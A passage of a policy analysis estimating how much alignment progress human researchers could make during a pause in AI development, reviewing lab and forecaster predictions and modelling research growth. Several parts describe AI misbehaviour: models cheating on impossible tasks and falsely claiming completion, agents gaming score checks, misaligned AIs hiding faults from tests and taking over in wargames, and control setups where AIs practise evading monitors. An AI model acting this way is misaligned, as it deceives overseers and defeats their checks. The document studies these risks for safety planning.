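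Leike might rate the first step more favorably, since simple changes to training have worked so well on current models. His test was whether the team would feel confident in its techniques, and two experts with the same evidence could differ in how confident they feel.

The second step is late, though perhaps not by much. By August 2026, Anthropic's agents were doing better than people's ideas on measurable faults in small models. But OpenAI still lists an automated AI researcher as something it has yet to build. Leike had said the project could take longer if AI capabilities advanced slowly, but they have advanced very quickly.

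### Interpretability by 2027

In his April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He was also willing to bet strongly that researchers would have something like a brain scan for AI models within five to ten years.

Amodei worried that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. A US lead of one or two years over China might then determine whether a working scan existed in time, because the United States could use part of that lead to work on interpretability. This claim about the value of a short pause relies on human researchers more than most such claims do. Amodei appealed to other companies, academics and neuroscientists to join the work, although he also expected AI to help interpret what researchers found.

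The 2027 goal is nearly due, though "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year, and nothing suggests that Anthropic is about to meet it. It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met it, because checking that a tool finds most of a model's problems requires knowing how many the model has. Researchers can plant problems and count how many an auditor finds, as Anthropic did with its hidden objective, but planted problems may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

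A pause would make Amodei's goal easier in one respect, because a frozen model would not change while researchers improved their tools. OpenAI mainly monitors its models by reading their written reasoning, and Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less as its models change. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. Forecasts made during a race, when models keep changing, may therefore be too pessimistic for a pause, at least about understanding the frozen model.

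### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ties the time available for safety work to how hard governments and companies are willing to try. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and provides about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Under Plan D, the company provides almost no support, so a small team does what it can with limited computing power. Under Plan E, hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk.

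Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If ten extra years were the only difference between the plans, each year would cut the remaining risk by about 21%. That is close to the 25% that Bostrom assumed for researchers with advanced AI tools, and two to four times the rate he assumed for earlier work.

However, the plans differ in much more than time, so the difference in risk between them doesn't measure the value of human research. Transformer quotes Greenblatt as writing that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", and under Plan A people try harder in every year. AI also does a lot of the work, and under Plans C and D people aim to get enough safety research out of AIs to hand the remaining work over to them.

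We will also be able to check these numbers at most once. If governments adopted Plan A and no takeover followed, a forecaster who had put the risk of takeover at 7% would look only a little better than one who had put it at 20%, because they had given that outcome chances of 93% and 80%.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and four co-authors, July 2026) turns Plan A into a year-by-year story. The project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ended in human extinction or in a few people holding irreversible power. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the idea is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

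Companies keep training more capable models for most of the delay. They stop for about six months in 2029, while the two countries set up ways to verify the deal, then resume under a limit that both governments raise together. They stop again in the 2030s, when AIs have reached the level of the best human experts.

Kokotajlo described the alignment work in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It has four stages:

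1. **Control.** AIs from several companies watch each other's work. Other AIs practise getting past the monitors, and people fix the weaknesses this exposes.
2. **Ordinary science.** Researchers change how they train models and observe the results. They remove tasks that a model can complete only by cheating, and redesign models so that their reasoning is easier to read. The result is an AI that is honest for reasons people understand, though nobody can prove that it will stay honest in every situation.
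3. **Mass research.** Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment.
4. **New designs.** They develop AI systems that people can understand much better, perhaps with mathematical proofs of how the systems will behave.

Kokotajlo thinks the second stage could succeed with a couple of years, a huge investment and permission to go slowly. Earlier stages would take longer than a few months because a clever misaligned AI could hide its faults from tests. Developers may also have to abandon a design and start again several times on the way to superintelligence. And safe designs may be less efficient. If a model whose reasoning people can read needs five times as much computing power, for example, developers would need time to add or free up that capacity.

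Kokotajlo believes alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but he doesn't expect the world to take that time. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

#### What the plan implies about people alone

In the same interview, Kokotajlo made the clearest human-only forecast in the table. He said a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research, and he wasn't sure it would be enough even with AI help. He found it plausible, though, that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve the problem in a few years.

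A human forecast derived from the AI one depends heavily on how much extra researchers speed up the work (λ). Suppose "a few years" means three, and 1,000 people replace the AIs. If extra researchers made no difference (λ = 0), the AIs' only advantage would be their speed, and people would need 300 years. At λ = 0.5, having a million times as many researchers would also make the AIs' work a thousand times as fast, so people would need 300,000 years.

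Neither answer is useful. The calculation assumes that the problem needs all of that AI labour, but Kokotajlo claimed only that this much would plausibly be enough. It also assumes that experiments go 100 times as fast when the researchers think 100 times as fast. A forecast of progress with such a large AI workforce is compatible with almost any estimate of what humans would achieve alone.

The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 games in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the two countries willing to make a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In a recent one that failed, the players cut the computing power for AI development but kept the research secret. Few people could work with the AIs, and the AIs couldn't do alignment research themselves. After several years, little had improved. Then a new American administration lifted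 the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

Kokotajlo recalls roughly two games ending like this. They resemble a human-only pause more closely than anything in the written scenario, but nobody did any alignment research in them, so the players' slow progress reflected what the people running the game expected.

### Why the plan doesn't wait longer

The project's Plan S would halt AI development for much longer. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of *AI 2040*, explains why the main plan aims to finish within a decade or two. One reason is that treaties break down. The United States and Russia kept nuclear arms agreements for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The project also estimates that a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could secretly build dangerous AI in somewhat more than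 ten years. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough to build it. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also continue during a pause.

These reasons limit how long a slowdown can last, but none is an estimate of how long alignment takes. A consultant whom the project paid to criticise the scenario had recommended deleting every date after the deal because the speed of alignment research is so hard to predict. The authors kept the dates, but their plan lets governments extend the pause if alignment is still unsolved. Alexander writes that if the AIs say they need until 2100, people should give them until 2100. The story ends in 2040, but the committee shouldn't treat that date as a research forecast.

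Kokotajlo is sympathetic to Plan S and might switch to it if he became convinced that an agreement could hold for decades. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic proposed that governments make a long halt more stable by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. If the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which governments could use to negotiate a new agreement. The critic also hoped that a century of waiting would make the world more peaceful, as the past century has done for Europe.

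One of the project's replies was that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more dangerous in a world where everyone else had stopped. Another was that a deal is much less beneficial if nobody advances AI or uses it heavily for useful work in the meantime. The second reply depends on how much progress people can make by themselves. If they can make good progress, a long halt is valuable even without better AI, but otherwise it mostly postpones the problem.

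Another critic wanted legal limits on publishing AI research, because someone might discover an algorithm that makes dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. Kokotajlo answered that such limits would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. The limits could also slow human alignment researchers, who rely on published work.

A critic asked how the AIs would become competent at philosophy, which they would need to settle questions such as what counts as suffering. One author agreed that this might be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The hope is that many people will make progress on it during the years when they have access to human-level AIs, so even this plan relies partly on people for a hard part of the problem.

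### The case for decades

Yudkowsky chose not to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* magazine that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe, in the sense of not killing literally everyone, could very reasonably take at least half as long. He based the 30-year figure on an analogy with the history of AI rather than on estimates for each part of the problem.

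In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt without saying when it should end. MIRI's proposed agreement has no fixed end date either, and would last until superintelligence can be developed safely. An open-ended halt makes sense if, as Soares argues, alignment needs a lot of serial time, but it gives the committee no number to use.

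MIRI also doubts that Plan A would get through its early stages. According to Kokotajlo, the objection is that decision-makers would approve AIs that only seemed aligned before anyone had built trustworthy ones, so the plan would never get the huge, trustworthy AI workforce it needs. He shares this concern. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators wrongly approve a dangerous system, and he says that people who are really afraid of this should prefer Plan S.

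Some people would use a long pause to make humans more intelligent and have those enhanced humans work on alignment. A critic of *AI 2040* suggested that we could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Kokotajlo replied that greatly raising everyone's intelligence would take at least 40 years or so, even if everything moved extremely quickly. He also pointed out that many people now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent, while the critic expected most enhanced people to want to stop the race.

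Enhancing only a small group would be faster, but still slow. One researcher in the discussion had written a well-known post about editing adults' genes and now considered it much too optimistic, but thought that genetic changes passed on through eggs, sperm or embryos were quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. If the first such children were born in 2040 and started research at 25, they would begin in 2065. Ordinary researchers would have to do all the work until then, including all of it during a pause of two or even ten years.

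### Which claims are about people alone, and whether anyone can score them

Greenblatt's plans, *AI 2040* and the later steps of Superalignment all rely on AI for much of the research, so none is a forecast of what humans would achieve alone. A few other claims are close to such a forecast. Pachocki, for example, has written that researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon, at least without more powerful AI. This theory would explain how a model applies what it has learned to new situations. If he is right, researchers would probably not develop one during a pause of a few years.

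| Forecast | Time | Test of success | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Six months or more | Independent experts confirm that the rules make AI safe | No, because the pause didn't happen |
| Yudkowsky | 30 years or more | Superhuman AI that doesn't kill everyone | Only if someone succeeds sooner |
| Superalignment's first step | Two years | The team is confident in its techniques | Roughly, and it looks like a miss |
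| Amodei | By 2027, or 2030 to 2035 | Tools reliably detect most problems | Soon, if people agree on a test |
| Kokotajlo | Probably more than ten years | Alignment is solved | Only after a long human-only pause |
| Pachocki | Not soon | A satisfactory theory of generalisation | No, because it has no date |

Only Kokotajlo explicitly ruled out AI labour. The others either made their forecasts when AI could do little research or allowed some help from the tools available at the time. None of them combined a deadline, a workforce, a clear test and a probability.

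The progress predicted by the two optimistic forecasts that are due or nearly due looks late, which is a reason to distrust short estimates. But short deadlines pass before long ones, so this record will make optimists look worse than pessimists for many years, whichever side is right. By 2026, only a solution to alignment could have proven Yudkowsky's estimate of 30 years wrong.

A forecaster could make a claim that the committee could score. For example, an independent team could plant hidden objectives in 100 copies of the frozen model, if the pause agreement allowed that much retraining. The forecaster would then state the probability that 1,000 researchers without AI labour could identify at least 80 of them within two years, with no more than five false alarms on 100 untouched copies. Several forecasters could answer the same question, along with easier versions that resolve after three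 or six months. The committee could then give more weight to the forecasters who did well on the early questions.

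## A worked estimate for pauses of one to ten years

The committee can also make its own estimate from the number of researchers and how fast that number grows. The estimate below is this report's illustration. Nobody has measured most of its inputs, so it is more useful for showing which inputs matter than for its totals.

### The basic projection

The estimate measures progress in doublings of cumulative effort, because in the research equation every doubling multiplies the stock of results by the same factor. It makes five assumptions:

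1. The number of alignment researchers has always grown by 21% a year, the rate fitted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and keeps growing at that rate during the pause.
2. Researchers don't get in each other's way (λ = 1).
3. A newcomer achieves as much as an experienced researcher.
4. Research on frozen models is as productive as research on improving ones.
5. AI did none of the research before the pause and does none during it.

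If each year's effort is 1.21 times the previous year's, the running total grows at the same rate. After T years,

cumulative effort = effort so far × 1.21^T

doublings = T × log₂(1.21) ≈ 0.275 × T

The last two columns apply this to a field that starts the pause with 800 people.

| Length of pause | Cumulative effort multiplies by | Doublings | Researchers at the end | Researcher-years added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
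| 1 year | 1.21 | 0.28 | 970 | 880 |
| 3 years | 1.77 | 0.83 | 1,420 | 3,200 |
| 5 years | 2.59 | 1.4 | 2,080 | 6,700 |
| 10 years | 6.73 | 2.8 | 5,400 | 24,000 |

A five-year pause would contain about 1.6 times as much human research as the field had done before it. The ratio is this high because the field's history is short. With steady growth of 21% a year, everything done so far equals only 5.2 years of work by the present workforce (1/ln 1.21), or about 4,200 researcher-years for 800 people.

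A rough check on that figure is to multiply each organisation's staff in the published list by the number of years it has existed. This gives a total of about 3,500 researcher-years by the end of 2025, compared with 3,200 from the smooth curve. The calculation overstates staff numbers in the early years, so 3,500 is too high for the people the list covers.

It also leaves people out, perhaps a third to a half of the field. This doesn't affect the number of doublings if the list has always missed the same share. Suppose the true workforce has always been *k* times the listed one. Then

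(k × past effort + k × new effort) / (k × past effort) = (past effort + new effort) / past effort

and *k* disappears. The undercount of 50 to 100% that one commenter suspected would be close to this case.

An undercount that has grown over time would not cancel out. If the true workforce were twice the listed one and all the missing people had only just arrived, a five-year pause would contain 2.1 doublings instead of 1.4. Academic safety research may have grown faster than the organisations on the list, so the real figure could be somewhat above 1.4.

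### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table keeps the pause at five years. Each row changes only one assumption, except for two that combine a hiring surge with a second change.

| Change | Doublings in five years |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| The workforce grows by 25% a year, before and during the pause | 1.6 |
| The workforce stays flat | 0.97 |
| The workforce grows fivefold at once, then stays flat | 2.5 |
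| The same jump, but newcomers achieve half as much | 1.9 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.69 |
| λ = 0.5, with the fivefold jump | 1.05 |
| The pause removes a 1.5-fold AI speed-up that all past research had | 1.04 |
| The pause removes a 1.5-fold AI speed-up that began two years ago | 1.25 |
| Frozen models make research half as productive | 0.85 |

If the workforce stays the same size, the first year of a pause adds 0.25 doublings and the fifth adds only 0.15. A fivefold increase in the workforce more than makes up for this decline, but a field of 800 would need 3,200 new people on the first day. If they arrived a year late, the five-year total would fall from 2.5 doublings to 2.3.

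If crowding lowers λ to 0.5, research speed grows by 10% a year instead of 21%, and the number of doublings halves. Five times as many staff work only 2.2 times as fast.

The halving may matter less than it seems. Steady growth produced the field's progress so far. If crowding means that only half as many doublings produced that progress, each doubling must have achieved twice as much, so a forecast of further steady growth stays the same. Crowding still lowers the estimated progress from the fivefold jump, because 1.05 doublings at twice the value are worth 2.1 of the original ones, compared with 2.5 without crowding.

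If AI tools now make researchers 1.5 times as fast, a strict ban on those tools cuts each future year's output by a third. The drop from 1.4 to 1.04 assumes that AI sped up all past work by the same factor, which can't be right because the field did much of its work before 2023. If the speed-up began only two years before the pause, the figure is 1.25 instead of 1.04.

Survey answers support the later start. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Answering the same question for three dates, they put the multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. They also reported a median threefold gain in speed, but METR expects gains in speed to be larger than gains in value.

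The speed-up could also be larger than 1.5. Kwa (2026) analyzed Anthropic's eightfold increase in code and found that, if each line was as good as before, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion. Losing a twofold speed-up would leave 1.14 doublings if researchers had had it for two years and 0.85 if they had always had it.

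The last row is a guess at how much the lack of new models would reduce progress. It applies this reduction starting on the first day of the pause, which overstates the loss if research slows down gradually.

### How many human years an AI-assisted year is worth

With AI help, the committee could pack more research into less time. Suppose a one-year pause runs at ten times the speed at which the human researchers started. It adds ten years of work at the present size of the field to the 5.2 already done. The growing human workforce would need T years to add as much, where

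5.2 × (1.21^T − 1) = 10

This gives T = 5.6 years. At forty times the starting speed, T is 11.3 years. Quadrupling the speed only doubles the equivalent time because the human workforce keeps growing, and by the eleventh year it is more than eight times its original size. A workforce of constant size would need 10 and 40 years, respectively.

These equivalences assume that AI speeds up all of the work. The last column instead assumes that a fifth of the work is checking by people, which takes as long as before.

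| AI speed-up during a one-year pause | Equivalent human-only pause | If people still do a fifth of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 4 times | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 times | 5.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 40 times | 11.3 years | 3.3 years |

With that much checking, a model that works forty times as fast saves only about seven more months of human research than one that works ten times as fast. A committee in this position would gain more from faster checking than from a stronger model.

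In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran an experiment with nine copies of Claude. They think the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing tests that agents can improve on without exploiting quirks of the data. Limiting score checks reduced the agents' cheating only when the limits were very strict, such as ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

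A tenfold speed-up is most plausible for problems that already have such tests, like the ten faults that Chen and colleagues gave their agents. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities work gives clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The author spent about a week on the forecast and calls the model behind it highly uncertain. If the forecast is right, and a pause began when AI had made capabilities research ten times faster, alignment research would start the pause with a speed-up of less than tenfold.

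#### Speed, copies and serial time

A tenfold speed-up can come from AI that thinks ten times as fast or from a much larger number of researchers. The difference matters for research whose steps must be done one after another. If a line of research needs eight consecutive years of human thought, an AI that was as good as a person and thought ten times as fast could finish it within a one-year pause. Many copies thinking at human speed would complete an eighth of it in that year, while people in a 5.6-year pause would complete 70%.

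Even a fast thinker has to wait for experiments, and Trammell notes that only technical advances, such as faster chips, can shorten a series of them. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but each training run in their own experiment took up to two hours. A hundred such runs, each depending on the last, could take about eight days no matter how many agents were used.

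With crowding at λ = 0.5, a year with ten times as much labour equals only 2.8 years of work by the growing human workforce. If AI instead makes research ten times as fast, the equivalent rises to 7.0 years, because crowding then slows only the humans. Before using any equivalence, the committee would need to know which of these "ten times" means.

#### Work that looks right but isn't

If half of what the AI produced were worthless and people could easily tell which half, a tenfold speed-up would become fivefold, and the year would equal 3.5 human years instead of 5.6. Losses this large are possible. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Models do better on solvable tasks, but some alignment problems may not be solvable during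 the pause.

Errors that nobody notices are worse, and the same paper warns that AI-generated studies may share more of them than human studies do, since the agents share weights and training data. Suppose five studies all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all rely on the same assumption and it has a 10% chance of being false. Counting the five studies as five units of progress would ignore this shared risk.

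Human researchers share assumptions too, as the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders showed. But the paper argues that training for human approval leaves behind the AI mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that some of these will be unlike human mistakes. An AI-assisted year could therefore produce 5.6 years' worth of research and still leave the committee less able to judge the next model than a slower human effort would.

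### From doublings to risk

The committee wants to know how much a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe, so it has to estimate how much each doubling lowers it. The microdoom model gives 1.2 percentage points. The table compares this with values of ten points and zero.

| Length of human-only pause | Doublings | At 0 points each | At 1.2 points each | At 10 points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.28 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
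| 3 years | 0.83 | 0 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| 5 years | 1.4 | 0 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 10 years | 2.8 | 0 | 3.3 | 28 |

Ten points per doubling is high but not absurd. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that research on weaker systems cuts the remaining risk by 5 or 10% a year. At those rates, five years of work would cut a 50% risk by 11 or 20 percentage points. That is 8 or 15 points per doubling when spread over 1.4 doublings.

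A doubling would be worth nothing if developers ignored the new methods or if none of them worked on later models.

Another guess comes from a comment on *A note about differential technological development*, the forum post that introduced Soares's 25-year example. The commenter thought each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5 to 1% of the future. This is close to the microdoom value, but it refers to doublings of calendar time, so the similarity isn't evidence for either number. Someone replied that people would probably build superintelligence before they understood its basic shape, so the time would be negative and doubling it would do harm.

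Even the 1.2-point estimate rests on a rough analogy, because the microdoom model counts careers and the projection counts years of work. If a career lasts 40 years, the 6,700 researcher-years in a five-year pause amount to about 167 careers. Adding 167 people to a field of 800 in the original model lowers the risk by 0.3 points, about a fifth of the 1.7 in the table, though neither conversion is clearly right.

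This last step contributes most of the uncertainty. When the assumptions in the five-year table are changed one at a time, including the hiring surge, the results range from 0.69 to 2.5 doublings, less than a factor of four. Combining three pessimistic assumptions (a flat workforce, λ = 0.5 and research that is half as productive) lowers the result to 0.31, an eighth of the highest figure. The value of a doubling could be wrong by far more. If 100,000 people would reduce the risk by two points instead of the 20 that the microdoom model assumes, a doubling would be worth 0.12 points, about one eightieth of the high value. The true value could also be zero, in which case hiring more people wouldn't reduce the risk.

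#### Which model is worth its risk

The value of a doubling also affects which AI the committee should use. The next table applies the projection to the earlier guesses about Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4, which make research 10, 20 and 40 times as fast. People alone would achieve 0.28 doublings in a one-year pause. The break-even value is the number of points a doubling must be worth for the extra research to offset the extra risk.

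| Model | Doublings in one year | Gain over people alone | Risk of using it | Break-even value of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 points | 0.16 points |
| Agent-3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Agent-4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 5 points | 1.8 points |

If a doubling is worth 1.2 points, Agent-3 is slightly better than Agent-2, with a net benefit of 1.4 points compared with 1.3, and Agent-4 does more harm than good. If a doubling is worth ten points, Agent-4 is the best of the three by a wide margin, and if it is worth nothing, the committee should refuse all three.

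These figures assume that the models' full speed applies to all of the work. If people still had to do a fifth of it at the old pace, a doubling would have to be worth about eight points for Agent-4 to break even. At 1.2 points per doubling, only Agent-2 would be worth using.
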